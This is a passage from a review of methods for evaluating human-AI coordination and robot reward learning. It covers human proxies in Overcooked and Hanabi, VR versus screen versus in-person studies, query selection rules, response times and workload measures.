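Participants significantly preferred the clone-trained agent to one from population play, in which a group of agents train together, even though teams delivered about as many soups with either. Tests with a proxy can't measure a preference like this. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses human feedback as its main measure for a related reason. People with strong habits may play below their best with any agent, so scores may not show how much better one agent suits them.

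### Whether proxies rank methods as people do

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested ranking preservation directly by ranking five training methods on two layouts, once by their scores with people and once by their scores with human proxies. All the methods except self-play train an agent with a varied group of partners, and they differ in how they create the variety.

| Method | Coordination Ring: people | Coordination Ring: proxy | Counter Circuit: people | Counter Circuit: proxy |
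|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| MEP | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FCP | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

They compared the orders with Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. On Counter Circuit, HSP and MEP each move by two places, so Σd² = 8 and r = 1 − 48/120 = 0.60. On Coordination Ring, r = 0.90.

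A correlation of 0.60 is weak evidence with only five methods, since a random order would do at least as well about one time in six. Much of the agreement comes from self-play, which was last in every test. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.80 and 0.20. On Counter Circuit, a researcher who relied on the proxy would have picked MEP, which came third with people. Counter Circuit is one of the two layouts on which Carroll and colleagues found that their clones modelled people poorly, so the clone's weakness may have caused the wrong ranking.

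Wang and colleagues propose test partners made without human recordings. Each partner earns the normal game reward plus a bonus or penalty for particular events, which gives it a distinctive style. The software then selects a set of partners that call for different responses. Rankings obtained with these partners had correlations of 0.90 and 1.00 with those obtained with humans. These results are promising, but they come from the paper that introduced the partners, and the ranks don't show how close the scores were.

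Another response to the limits of cloning is to add skilled artificial partners. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), a follow-up paper on COLE, did this because the small amount of human data limits what a proxy can do. But skill alone isn't enough. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary self-play agents as test partners, the resulting rankings correlated with the human rankings at only 0.70 and 0.10.

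Some recent papers report results with both proxies and people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested its method with human proxies and with 40 participants. Zhang, Liang and colleagues also used both in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), and their method ranked first with each. They tested it with 73 people on two of the five layouts.

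But their proxy still comes from Carroll's 2019 recordings. They cloned it from five test trials on each of four layouts and three on Forced Coordination. Each trial records two players, so the proxy represents at most ten people per layout, and at most six on Forced Coordination. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that have used Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners. Collecting more recordings would be an inexpensive way to improve the studies that rely on these clones.

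### Stronger proxies for Hanabi

More data doesn't by itself make a clone reliable. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) cloned players from 147,621 recorded games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points, but the team scores 0 after three mistakes. When three clones played together, they scored 0 in about 71% of games.

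The researchers therefore used each clone as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The new policy practised with copies of itself, but paid a penalty for departing from the clone:

loss = (1 − λ) × game loss + λ × divergence from the clone

The game loss pushes the policy towards higher scores. The divergence measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from the clone's in each situation. Suppose the clone gives a hint 80% of the time and plays a card 20% of the time. A policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.19, while one that hints 10% of the time and plays a card 90% of the time has a divergence of 1.36. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3.

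The penalty was essential. With λ = 0, the policy drifted into habits that didn't work with human-style play. In three-player games with two of the finished proxies, this policy averaged 6.9 points, while the original clone averaged 18.9.

The finished proxies almost never scored 0. They averaged about 22.8 points in two-player games and 21.0 in three-player games, compared with 23.1 and 22.9 for the people in the recordings. Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways whether the proxies still played like people:

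- They paired the proxies with the original clones. Most teams scored well, though some games failed completely.
- They used the proxies to predict people's actions in games held out from training. The two-player proxies were right 63% of the time, which was 3 and 8 percentage points lower than the clones they started from. The three-player proxies were right 43% and 44% of the time.
- They compared two averages: how much players knew about the cards they played, and how often they gave a hint when they could. The proxies were within 0.03 of the human figures on both, on a scale from 0 to 1.

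The second check is the most informative because it uses people's actual choices. It shows that the proxies became stronger partners but somewhat worse predictors of people. The first check compares the proxies with other models. The third could miss many differences between players, since two players can hint equally often but mean quite different things by their hints.

The recordings also come from an unusual group. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) points out that players on the website that supplied the recordings follow a system of conventions that their community publishes and teaches. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the system is a collection of techniques that players mix and adapt, so the games contain varied styles. That may be true, but a beginner who hasn't learned the conventions would probably play very differently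 from the proxies.

The challenge keeps the test partners on a server so that no one can train against them. Entrants can learn from 3,079 published games, then register in advance for a single run of 1,000 test games. Access to the full dataset makes a large difference. In two-player games, an agent trained with a clone of the published games scored 19.4, while one trained with a clone of the full dataset scored 22.6, almost the same as the proxies score with each other.

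Predicting human actions and playing well with human proxies were quite separate skills. A behaviour clone trained on the published games predicted human actions best among the two-player entries but averaged only 2.1 points with the proxies. The top entry, off-belief learning, used no human data and averaged 21.0 points, though it predicted human actions less well. No people took part in these tests. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be to compare how people play with the proxies and how they play with other people, but they leave this to future work.

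### Resembling people and being useful

A human proxy can serve as a training partner or a test partner. A training partner, like a VLM's labels, only has to produce a good robot, so it may not need to resemble a person. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether resemblance to people still helps predict which models will be good training partners.

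Researchers built eight models of motorway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. Some follow fixed rules with settings fitted to human data, and others learn from the data directly. Two of the driver models accelerate and steer at random. They then measured how closely each model's behaviour resembled recorded human behaviour.

One measure compares human and simulated behaviour on features such as speed, acceleration and distance to the car in front, then averages the differences. The table lists the drivers from most to least human-like on this measure.

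| Driver model | Average difference from people | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned, simple network | 0.03 | 63.1% |
| Random | 0.05 | 90.8% |
| Random, with wider steering | 0.06 | 98.2% |
| Learned, mixture of possible actions | 0.10 | 49.4% |
| Learned, attention network | 0.15 | 44.6% |
| Gipps rules | 0.23 | 0.0% |
| Krauß rules | 0.29 | 0.0% |
| Intelligent Driver Model rules | 0.31 | 0.1% |

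The most human-like driver on this measure crashed 63% of the time, and the next most human-like two were the random drivers. Much of this is probably because the measure treats each feature separately. High speeds and short gaps both occur on real motorways, but a driver who combines them at the wrong moment will crash.

To find out which models were useful, the researchers trained a separate robot policy with each one. They tested every policy against a second set of models, which they had fitted to human recordings held out from the first set, and averaged its scores. They then calculated how much a designer would lose by choosing the training partner that looked best on a given measure:

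regret = (best policy's score − chosen policy's score) / (best policy's score − worst policy's score)

If the best policy scores 30, the worst scores 10 and the chosen one scores 25, the regret is 5/20 = 0.25. Regret ranges from 0, when the measure picks the best training partner, to 1, when it picks the worst.

The next table gives results for four measures. Fréchet distance compares the distributions of human and simulated movements. Density is high when simulated movements fall where human ones are concentrated, and coverage is high when they span the full human range. These three measures depend on how the software summarises each movement, so the researchers tried many settings.

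| Measure | Regret, driving | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|
| Average feature difference | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Coverage | 0.00 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

None of the measures was reliable in both tasks. For driving, the crash-prone clone scored best on average feature difference, and training with it produced the best policy, or one too close to the best to distinguish. For handover, the model that scored best on the same measure also had movements that looked human to the researchers, but training with it produced the worst of the six policies. Density worked well for handover but not for driving. With Fréchet distance, changing only the size of the network that summarises the movements could change the selected driver from an excellent choice to a poor one.

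Jiang and colleagues also compare each measure with a baseline meant to represent choosing a model at random, but they calculate it by averaging the regret of all the measures rather than of all the models. A measure that beats this baseline is therefore better than the average measure, but not necessarily better than a random choice of model.

A driver who causes trouble may be a useful training partner because the robot learns to cope with difficult situations. This seems to have a limit, since the random drivers crashed even more and led to poor policies. The pattern was also less clear in handover, where both sides share a goal. FCP's success with untrained and half-trained partners fits the same idea, and FCP has the advantage of having been tested with people.

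Even training with the exact test partner wasn't always best. When the test drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the policy trained with that model scored 26.9, and five of the seven policies trained with other models scored higher. In Overcooked, training with the test partner (the gold standard) had helped, so its benefit seems to depend on the task.

Jiang and colleagues' final test also used models instead of people. This matters most for the driving result, because five of the eight kinds of driver crash often. A policy trained with a reckless driver may have scored well partly because many of its test partners were also reckless. That can't be the whole explanation, since policies trained with the learned drivers also did fairly well with the careful, rule-based drivers. But real motorway drivers rarely crash, so a different training partner might be best for driving among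 them. The handover result would be easier to check with people, who could pass objects to a robot arm running each of the six policies.

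## Real people judging robots on screens, in virtual reality and in person

Tests with real people don't always use real robots. Christiano's contractors and the crowd workers who labelled the offline benchmarks all watched simulated robots on screens. This matters little if the robot exists only in a simulator, but someone who watches a delivery robot on a laptop can't hear its motors, judge its distance properly or worry that it might hit them.

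Researchers can show people a robot in four main ways, and each leaves something out.

| Format | What the person does | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Online video | Watches recordings at home | Depth, touch, physical risk, supervision by the experimenter, and any influence on the robot |
| Online simulation | Moves a character around a virtual room with a keyboard | Depth, touch, physical risk and supervision |
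| Virtual reality (VR) | Wears a headset and sees the robot from inside the scene | Touch and physical risk, and usually a large sample, because people must come to a laboratory |
| In person | Shares a room with the robot | Large and varied samples, dangerous situations and exact repetition |

Researchers can put some of these things back. For example, *Feel the Presence* (2026), a VR study of robots that get stuck and ask passers-by for help, compares gloves that simulate touch with ordinary hand controllers. In-person tests are also incomplete. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) points out that noise and divided attention in public places can stop people from understanding a robot's signals, a problem that tests in a quiet laboratory wouldn't reveal.

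### The same 25 pairs in three interfaces

*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the interface changes people's preferences by asking 31 people to judge a simulated wheeled robot. In each scene, the robot drove to a goal past boxes and a person standing still. Participants saw two routes with the same start and goal, one after the other, and chose the one they preferred. They couldn't replay the routes or call them equal.

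Each participant judged the same 25 pairs three times, once with each interface. In VR, they stood where the person in the scene was standing. The first-person video showed the view from that spot on a flat screen, with the camera turning to follow the robot. The top-down video showed the whole route, with a wooden mannequin in the person's place. The order of the interfaces and of the pairs was random. Participants gave 2,325 answers in total.

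| Interfaces compared | Same answer from the same person |
|---|---|
| VR and top-down video | 69.2% |
| VR and first-person video | 68.6% |
| Top-down and first-person video | 67.0% |

Since there are only two possible answers, these rates imply that people gave the same answer in all three interfaces on about 52% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen each answer by coin flip.

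Participants felt more confident about their judgements in VR than with either video, and about nine in ten ranked it first for future use. But confidence is a poor guide to label quality. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) compared two video interfaces for labelling robot behaviour and found that people were significantly more consistent with one of them but not significantly more confident.

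### How often people contradict themselves

People sometimes give different answers to the same question. De Heuvel and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, because each pair appeared only once in each interface. Suppose a participant prefers the same route in a pair in every interface, but picks the other one by mistake one time in five. Their answers in two interfaces will match if both are correct or both are mistakes, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The observed rates are therefore compatible with the interface having no effect.

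The similarity of the three rates also fits this explanation. If depth had a large effect on preferences, those given for the two flat videos should agree with each other more than either set agrees with those given in VR, but they agreed slightly less.

Lyu and colleagues provide a rough baseline. They asked 42 people to compare videos of a robot arm moving cans. Each person judged 105 pairs, then judged 10 of them again in the same session. People repeated their earlier answer 79% of the time with an ordinary interface, and 89% of the time with one that highlighted key moments and unusual features. If people in the navigation study would also have repeated their answers 79% of the time, about 21 of the 32 percentage points of disagreement would have occurred even with the same interface. The true share could be higher, since Lyu's participants saw the two videos side by side and controlled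 the playback.

How consistently people judge robot navigation seems to vary a lot by person and by question. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four raters each scored 200 scenes twice, and their self-consistency ranged from fairly good to almost perfect. But *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) discarded eight of 34 raters for very low self-consistency, though it used only five repeated questions to measure this.

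De Heuvel and colleagues also conclude that participants differed considerably in how much the interface affected them. The standard deviation between participants was 9.6 points when comparing VR with top-down video, 11.8 when comparing VR with first-person video, and 14.2 when comparing the two videos. With 25 pairs per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points if everyone were equally consistent. So only the comparison of the two videos gives good evidence that people really differ.

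The direction of the changes is better evidence that the interface matters. When people chose differently on a screen and in VR, they tended to prefer the shorter, more direct route on the screen, and sometimes the one that passed closer to the person. Random errors would favour long and short routes about equally. But De Heuvel and colleagues ran no significance tests on this shift, because they hadn't controlled how the two routes in each pair differed. Shorter routes may also pass closer to the person, so the changes in length and distance could be a single effect.

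### What robots learned from each interface

De Heuvel and colleagues then fitted a reward model to the 775 answers from each interface and used it to train a policy. The learned reward had a weight of 20%, and a hand-written reward for reaching the goal quickly and smoothly without collisions had a weight of 80%. They tested each policy on 1,000 random scenes, along with a policy trained on the hand-written reward alone.

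| Measure | VR labels | Top-down labels | First-person labels | No human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Route length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Area under the path (smaller is more direct) | 2.2 m² | 1.8 m² | 3.4 m² | 2.1 m² |
| Collisions | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

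The policy trained on VR labels kept 13 cm further from the person and took less direct routes than the one trained on top-down labels, which matches the shift in people's answers. But the policy trained on first-person labels took the longest and least direct routes of all, even though people preferred shorter and more direct routes on both kinds of screen than in VR.

Something other than people's preferences may therefore explain part of the difference. Two policies trained on identical labels can also differ by chance, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. The differences in collision rates are also small enough to be due to chance, although de Heuvel and colleagues cite the 4.9% as a sign that the first-person policy prioritizes safety.

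They conclude that VR labels produced the best balance of efficiency and safety. But nobody asked people to judge the finished policies, so it isn't clear whether participants would prefer the extra 13 cm.

### Real or simulated, taking part or watching

De Heuvel's experiment has no real robot to compare with VR. Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) included one in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, but they measured people's opinions of the robot and didn't use those opinions to train it. They divided 160 people equally among four conditions: meeting the robot in a laboratory, meeting it in a simulation of the same room, watching a video of someone else's real meeting, and watching a video of someone else's simulated meeting.

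There were two tasks. In one, the person followed the robot along a set route. In the other, the robot led the person to four pictures, moved away while the person counted objects in each, and then came back. Afterwards, participants rated the robot and how demanding the tasks had been. The ratings ran from 1 to 7, except for the two social ratings, which ran from 1 to 5. The table gives averages wherever a difference was statistically significant.

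| Rating | Real and simulated | Taking part and watching |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, following | Real 4.85, simulated 4.55 | Not significant |
| Competence, pictures | Not significant | Taking part 5.56, watching 5.20 |
| Discomfort | Not significant | Not significant |
| Appeal as a social partner | Not significant | Not significant |
| Understanding of people, following | Real 2.23, simulated 2.56 | Not significant |
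| Understanding of people, pictures | Real 2.47, simulated 2.79 | Not significant |
| Mental demand | Real 2.45, simulated 3.15 | Not significant |
| Effort | Real 2.51, simulated 3.18 | Depended on the environment |
| Frustration | Real 1.68, simulated 2.21 | Not significant |
| Physical demand and time pressure | Not significant | Not significant |

All the differences are modest, and some of the averages are misleading. On the following task, people who saw the real robot in person gave it 4.65 for competence, close to the simulated average of 4.55. The real robot's higher average came mostly from people who watched it on video, who gave it 5.05.

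The result for effort has a similar problem. Effort averaged 1.98 in the laboratory and 3.53 in the interactive simulation. Among people who only watched videos, it averaged 3.05 for the real robot, and the published averages imply about 2.8 for the simulated one. So simulation seemed harder only when people took part. Steering with a keyboard may be harder than walking, but Tsoi and colleagues recruited the laboratory participants through flyers and word of mouth and everyone else through a crowdsourcing website, so the groups might also have differed to begin with. They suggest repeating the experiment with everyone in the laboratory.

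They recommend interactive simulation over video as a substitute for meeting a robot, but their evidence is thin. For each substitute, they made eight comparisons with opinions about the robot in the laboratory. The interactive simulation differed significantly in one, the real video in one and the simulated video in two. In an earlier experiment with a different robot and no real-world condition, some of the same researchers found the opposite effect on competence, with people who watched a video rating the robot higher than people who took part.

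### Earlier work on video and presence

Researchers have been asking for about twenty years whether video can replace live trials. In *Comparing human robot interaction scenarios using live and video based methods*, a pilot study of a robot that fetched objects, Woods and colleagues (2006) found moderate to high agreement between people's opinions of the robot's live and filmed approaches. They still warned against replacing live trials with video.

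Their larger follow-up tested something close to ranking preservation by having 42 people experience the same robot approaches live and on video. In both formats, people seated at a table found approaches from the front left and front right most comfortable and those from behind least comfortable. On video, they also rated the frontal approaches as more efficient than those from behind, but in the live trial they showed no significant preference on efficiency.

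The difference between approaching from the front and approaching from behind is large and obvious, so the result doesn't show that video can reveal preferences between routes that pass a person at slightly different distances.

Other experiments have found that people behave differently when the robot is in the room. In one that Tsoi and colleagues describe, people moved books with a robot that was either present or on live video. They were more likely to carry out an unusual request from the robot when it was present, and also kept further away from it. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015), a survey of such experiments, found that people responded no differently to physical robots and virtual characters when both appeared on a screen. The difference may therefore come from having the robot in the room, in which case more realistic video wouldn't remove it.

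The book-moving result and de Heuvel's results both suggest that screens make people too tolerant of a robot that comes close. But VR may make them too wary. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people let a robot come closer in the real world than in VR. If the same is true of de Heuvel's task, the VR labels would exaggerate how much space people want, and the flat-screen labels might be more accurate.

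### Similar scores from different behaviour

Dallas and colleagues' own experiment shows that people can get similar scores while behaving differently. They asked 28 people to protect computer servers in two campus buildings with the help of patrolling robots. Half worked in the real buildings and half in an on-screen replica. Participants had to interrupt actors playing hackers and stop the servers from overheating, while the robots sent alerts to a phone.

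The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, trust, awareness of the situation or sense of presence. But with 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. In the last of three trials, people in the real buildings reported more physical demand, while people in the replica reported more mental demand.

In the real buildings, most people stayed in a monitoring room and watched the screens, while people in the replica more often patrolled between the servers. People in the real buildings compared the robots to pagers and "glorified security cameras", while people in the replica more often described them as assistants. The researchers who sorted these comments knew which group each person was in, which could have influenced the sorting.

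Moving a study from online to in person can change some opinions but not others. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) compares an online and a physical study of an AI system that talks people through a repair. Ratings of helpfulness were 4.21 online and 4.60 in person, a difference that could be due to chance. Ratings of trust and competence were significantly lower in person, at 4.87 compared with 5.74 online. The online study was separate and came first, so differences between the participants could have contributed to these results.

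### Opinions and teaching signals

Most of this evidence concerns people's opinions of a robot, such as how competent it seems, rather than teaching signals, which are the answers or actions the robot learns from. Either can change without the other. For example, if people online rate every robot half a point higher than people in a laboratory do, a learner that uses comparisons still receives the same labels because the robots' order is unchanged.

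Tsoi and colleagues tested one robot with one way of navigating, so their results can't show whether people would rank two ways of navigating in the same order in each format. A designer who trains robots on people's comparisons needs to know this. De Heuvel's experiment measures teaching signals, but only on screens and in VR.

Researchers could extend this work to a real robot fairly easily, because the dataset records both routes in every pair and the positions of the obstacles and the person. The robot could drive the same routes past a participant standing in the same place. Repeating a few pairs within each format would show how much of the disagreement comes from the format and how much from people's own inconsistency.

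### What can move online

Remote studies let many people in different countries take part at once, without travelling or facing any danger from the robot. They can also include people whom laboratory studies often miss. The average age was 24.6 in de Heuvel's study and about 23 in Dallas's, whereas 128 of Tsoi's 160 participants, most of them recruited online, were 35 or older. A rougher measurement that includes older people may be more useful than a precise measurement of what students want.

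Tsoi and colleagues paid about $15 an hour in both settings, so working online saved them scheduling, travel and laboratory time, not pay. Remote studies still have technical problems. Tsoi and colleagues had to exclude 53 of their 213 recruits, mostly because of incomplete recordings or surveys and other technical problems in the interactive conditions. Distraction and misunderstandings of the task are also harder to notice without an experimenter in the room.

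Moving a study online should affect comparisons and ratings of finished behaviour least, as long as the person can see what matters. Spoken or written comments should also change little under that condition. A video can show whether a robot put a cup on the table, but not how hard it squeezed someone's hand.

Stopping the robot is harder to reproduce. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a stapler instead of a water bottle. Someone in the room might stop it at once, but a recorded clip runs to the end. An interactive simulation can include a stop button, though people may wait longer to press it, since nothing can break and nobody can get hurt.

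People can also demonstrate a task in a simulation, but they may not act as they would in the real world. A robot that copied Dallas's participants to learn how to guard servers would have learned from one group to watch monitors and from the other to patrol. Awkward controls could also add errors. Several people in the replica complained that their character walked too slowly, although Dallas and colleagues had matched its speed to each person's walking pace.

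Physical correction is lost when a study moves to a screen. When someone pushes a robot arm onto a better path, the robot can measure the force, and the person can feel the arm's weight and resistance. Someone at a computer could drag a simulated arm with a mouse, but that would indicate only where the arm should go, and the person would feel nothing. A remote study would therefore test a different kind of feedback. Unplanned reactions, such as stepping back when a robot comes too close, are also lost on a screen.

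## Counting queries and measuring the effort of teaching

A query is a single request for feedback. Pushing a robot arm onto a better path takes more effort than clicking on the better of two clips, but each counts as one query. Researchers usually plot a method's performance against the number of queries because a simulated teacher has no other effort to measure. It answers instantly, and its script doesn't model fatigue, so the thousandth answer is no harder to give than the first.

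Counting queries can mislead. In an invented example, one method needs 60 comparisons, which take a person 13 seconds each, and another needs 20 corrections, which take 45 seconds each. The second method needs fewer queries, but the corrections take 15 minutes in total and the comparisons take 13. A researcher who tested both methods with a simulated teacher would see only the number of queries and would pick the slower method.

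The time per answer differs widely even between studies that use only comparisons. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. The people who labelled robot-arm videos for Lyu and colleagues watched up to eight seconds per video and took about 12 seconds per pair with an ordinary interface. A thousand answers would take about an hour at the first rate and more than three hours at the second.

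### Informative questions that nobody can answer

Counting queries encourages researchers to get as much as possible out of each one, which can make the questions harder. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes a household robot that needs to learn how fast to move and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. The most efficient question seems to be one that splits this range in half, so the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but people can't see the difference between the two speeds.

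The rule behind such questions is volume removal, which picks the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. For two clips, the score depends only on p, the chance that the teacher picks the first clip, averaged over all the candidates:

score = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

The score is highest when p = 0.5, which can happen either because the candidates disagree about which clip is better or because they all rate the clips as equally good. Two identical clips therefore get the highest score, although the robot would learn nothing from the answer. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice only because the software usually fails to find the highest-scoring question and returns a more useful one. B-Pref's rule of picking pairs for which one model's prediction is close to 50–50 has the same weakness.

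They recommend information gain instead:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − teacher's expected uncertainty

The first term measures how poorly the robot can predict the answer. The second measures how unsure the teacher would be of the answer if a given candidate were the true reward, averaged over the candidates. Both are measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, reward 1 and reward 2.

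| Pair of clips | Chance of picking the first clip (reward 1, reward 2) | Volume removal score | Uncertainty about the answer | Teacher's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Different, and the rewards disagree | 95%, 5% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Different, but the rewards agree | 95%, 95% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

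Volume removal ranks the first two pairs equally, while information gain picks the second. The third pair is just as easy to answer, but the robot can already predict the teacher's answer.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket, with 100 simulated users. On every task, information gain led to more accurate reward weights after the same number of questions. The users also gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. But these users followed the same formula the software used to predict which questions would be easy, so the test couldn't show whether real people would find those questions easy.

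The user study measured how hard the questions were for people to answer. Fifteen people taught the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 taught a real Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, without knowing which rule had produced which question. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. Volume removal also produced several pairs that people said they couldn't tell apart, and on both simulated tasks this happened significantly more often than with information gain. On those two tasks, people preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from information gain.

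The two rules therefore ranked in the same order with simulated users and with people. However, participants had first ranked the features of the task, which was meant to make them more consistent and may have made all the questions easier. Bıyık and colleagues didn't time the answers, so the study doesn't show how many minutes the easier questions saved.

Bıyık and colleagues also propose a stopping rule. Each question has a cost, and the robot stops asking when the information it expects from the best remaining question is worth less than that cost. If a question costs the equivalent of 0.1 bits and the best one left is expected to add 0.08, the robot stops. They prove that this rule is optimal, because the answers to earlier questions can only reduce the information that a later one is expected to add. It is hard to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. They tuned the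 cost on simulated users, who give up no time by answering.

### Hard questions in simulation and with people

Tests with a simulated teacher can also fail to show how hard a method's questions are for people. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that designs the scene as well as the robot's routes through it. In simulated navigation, one baseline, which shows random routes in random scenes, was about as accurate as CRED. With 25 people as teachers, the rewards learned through CRED had a median correlation of 0.78 with the intended reward, compared with 0.57 for the baseline. People also rated CRED's questions as easier, at 6.0 out of 7 compared with 4.5.

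Tung and colleagues explain that the random routes didn't have to reach the goal. This made the routes more varied, which helped when a script answered the questions, but people found them hard to interpret. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) similarly notes that questions which are informative for a robot can seem arbitrary and misleading to a person. Asking people fewer questions may also have contributed to the reversal, since they answered only six per task and the simulated users answered more.

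Simulation can also understate how much a method helps. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied a robot that explains which aspect of a task it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on that. In simulation, adding these explanations to a standard method led to worse results in all four settings. With 12 people, explanations significantly improved the learned reward. The simulated teacher already weighed every aspect of the task correctly, so an explanation could only narrow its answer, whereas people can't attend to everything at once and could benefit from being told where to focus.

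### Time on task

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, timed two ways of teaching a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. People either watched two movements and chose the better one, or watched one movement and typed a comment, such as a request to stay further from the stove. Ten people tried both methods, with 20 queries each. Commenting took 11.3% less time per query than choosing, including the typing, and people's ratings of the robot's behaviour improved more quickly.

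A query count would have shown the faster learning but not the time saved on each answer. The average also doesn't show a difference between the methods, because the time people needed for a comment varied more from one movement to the next.

People's impressions of time differed much more between the two methods than the measured times did. Nine of the ten were satisfied with the time efficiency of comments, and only one with that of comparisons. They may have been judging how quickly the robot improved rather than how quickly they could answer. However, eight found comparisons convenient and six found comments convenient, so the faster method wasn't more convenient for everyone.

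Lyu and colleagues' interface raised people's consistency from 79% to 89%, but it also raised the average time to label 115 pairs from 1,350 to 1,877 seconds. If we treat every answer as a choice between two clips and assume that people err equally often on every pair, the consistency rates imply that they chose the clip they really preferred 88% of the time with the ordinary interface and 94% with the new one. By this rough calculation, an answer carries about 0.47 bits with the ordinary interface and 0.68 with the new one. That is 43% more information per query, but each query took 39% longer, so the two interfaces produced about the same amount of information per minute.

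Labelling took 23 to 31 minutes on average, in sessions that lasted 90 to 120 minutes. Instructions, loading, questionnaires and interviews took up the rest. People became faster as they went on, so a short pilot would overestimate the time per query.

### Response time as feedback

The time a person takes to answer can also help the robot learn. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this to estimate how strong a preference is. In its model, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, a. If option A is better than option B by v, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, and

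average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Decision time adds information mainly when preferences are strong. With a = 1 and v = 3, the person picks A in 99.8% of choices and takes 0.33 time units on average. With v = 6, the person almost always picks A and takes 0.17 units. The choices look the same in both cases, but the decision time is half as long in the second, which shows that the preference is twice as strong.

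The paper tests this with simulated people, each fitted to a real participant's choices and response times. The learner has a fixed amount of time instead of a fixed number of queries. Using both choices and response times led to fewer errors than using choices alone. A rule that favoured close calls did worse than either method, although it had an advantage in a test with a fixed number of queries. In that test the software also knew the true preferences, so the switch to a time limit isn't the only possible reason for the difference. But close calls do take longer to answer, which is a disadvantage only when time is limited. A simulated teacher can therefore give a realistic measure of effort if researchers fit it to human response times.

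Timing is less useful when people are distracted, as crowd workers may be, because a long pause can come from a difficult choice or an interruption. In robot teaching, people also have to watch the clips before they can decide. The model treats the time before a decision begins as constant, which is doubtful if clips differ in length or people replay some of them.

### Skipped questions and failed attempts

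A skipped question takes time without producing a label. If people skip a quarter of the pairs, a researcher who wants 300 labels has to show them 400. Counting only the labels leaves out the other 100 pairs. People skip close pairs more often, and those pairs are also slow to judge.

Counting demonstrations also misses some of the effort of teaching. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) asked 26 people to teach a robot with ten demonstrations each, and measured the total time people spent and the number of failed attempts, neither of which can be worked out from the number of demonstrations.

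### Workload and willingness to continue

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire about a task a person has just done. The standard version has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they did. Researchers often adapt it, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. For example, *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares teaching by hand, by joystick and by gesture, leaves out time pressure and uses ratings from 1 to 7.

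Workload can differ even when the number of queries is the same. CRED's participants answered six questions per task with every method, but their median workload was 1.83 with CRED and 2.67 with the random routes. In the study by Merker and colleagues, every version of the method asked ten questions per task, but explanations significantly reduced workload. Better question selection improved the learned reward but had no effect on workload.

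Merker and colleagues also tested the common belief that comparisons are less work than demonstrations. They compared their participants with 12 people from an earlier study who had moved a robot arm by hand.

| Average NASA-TLX score | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | Yes |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | No |
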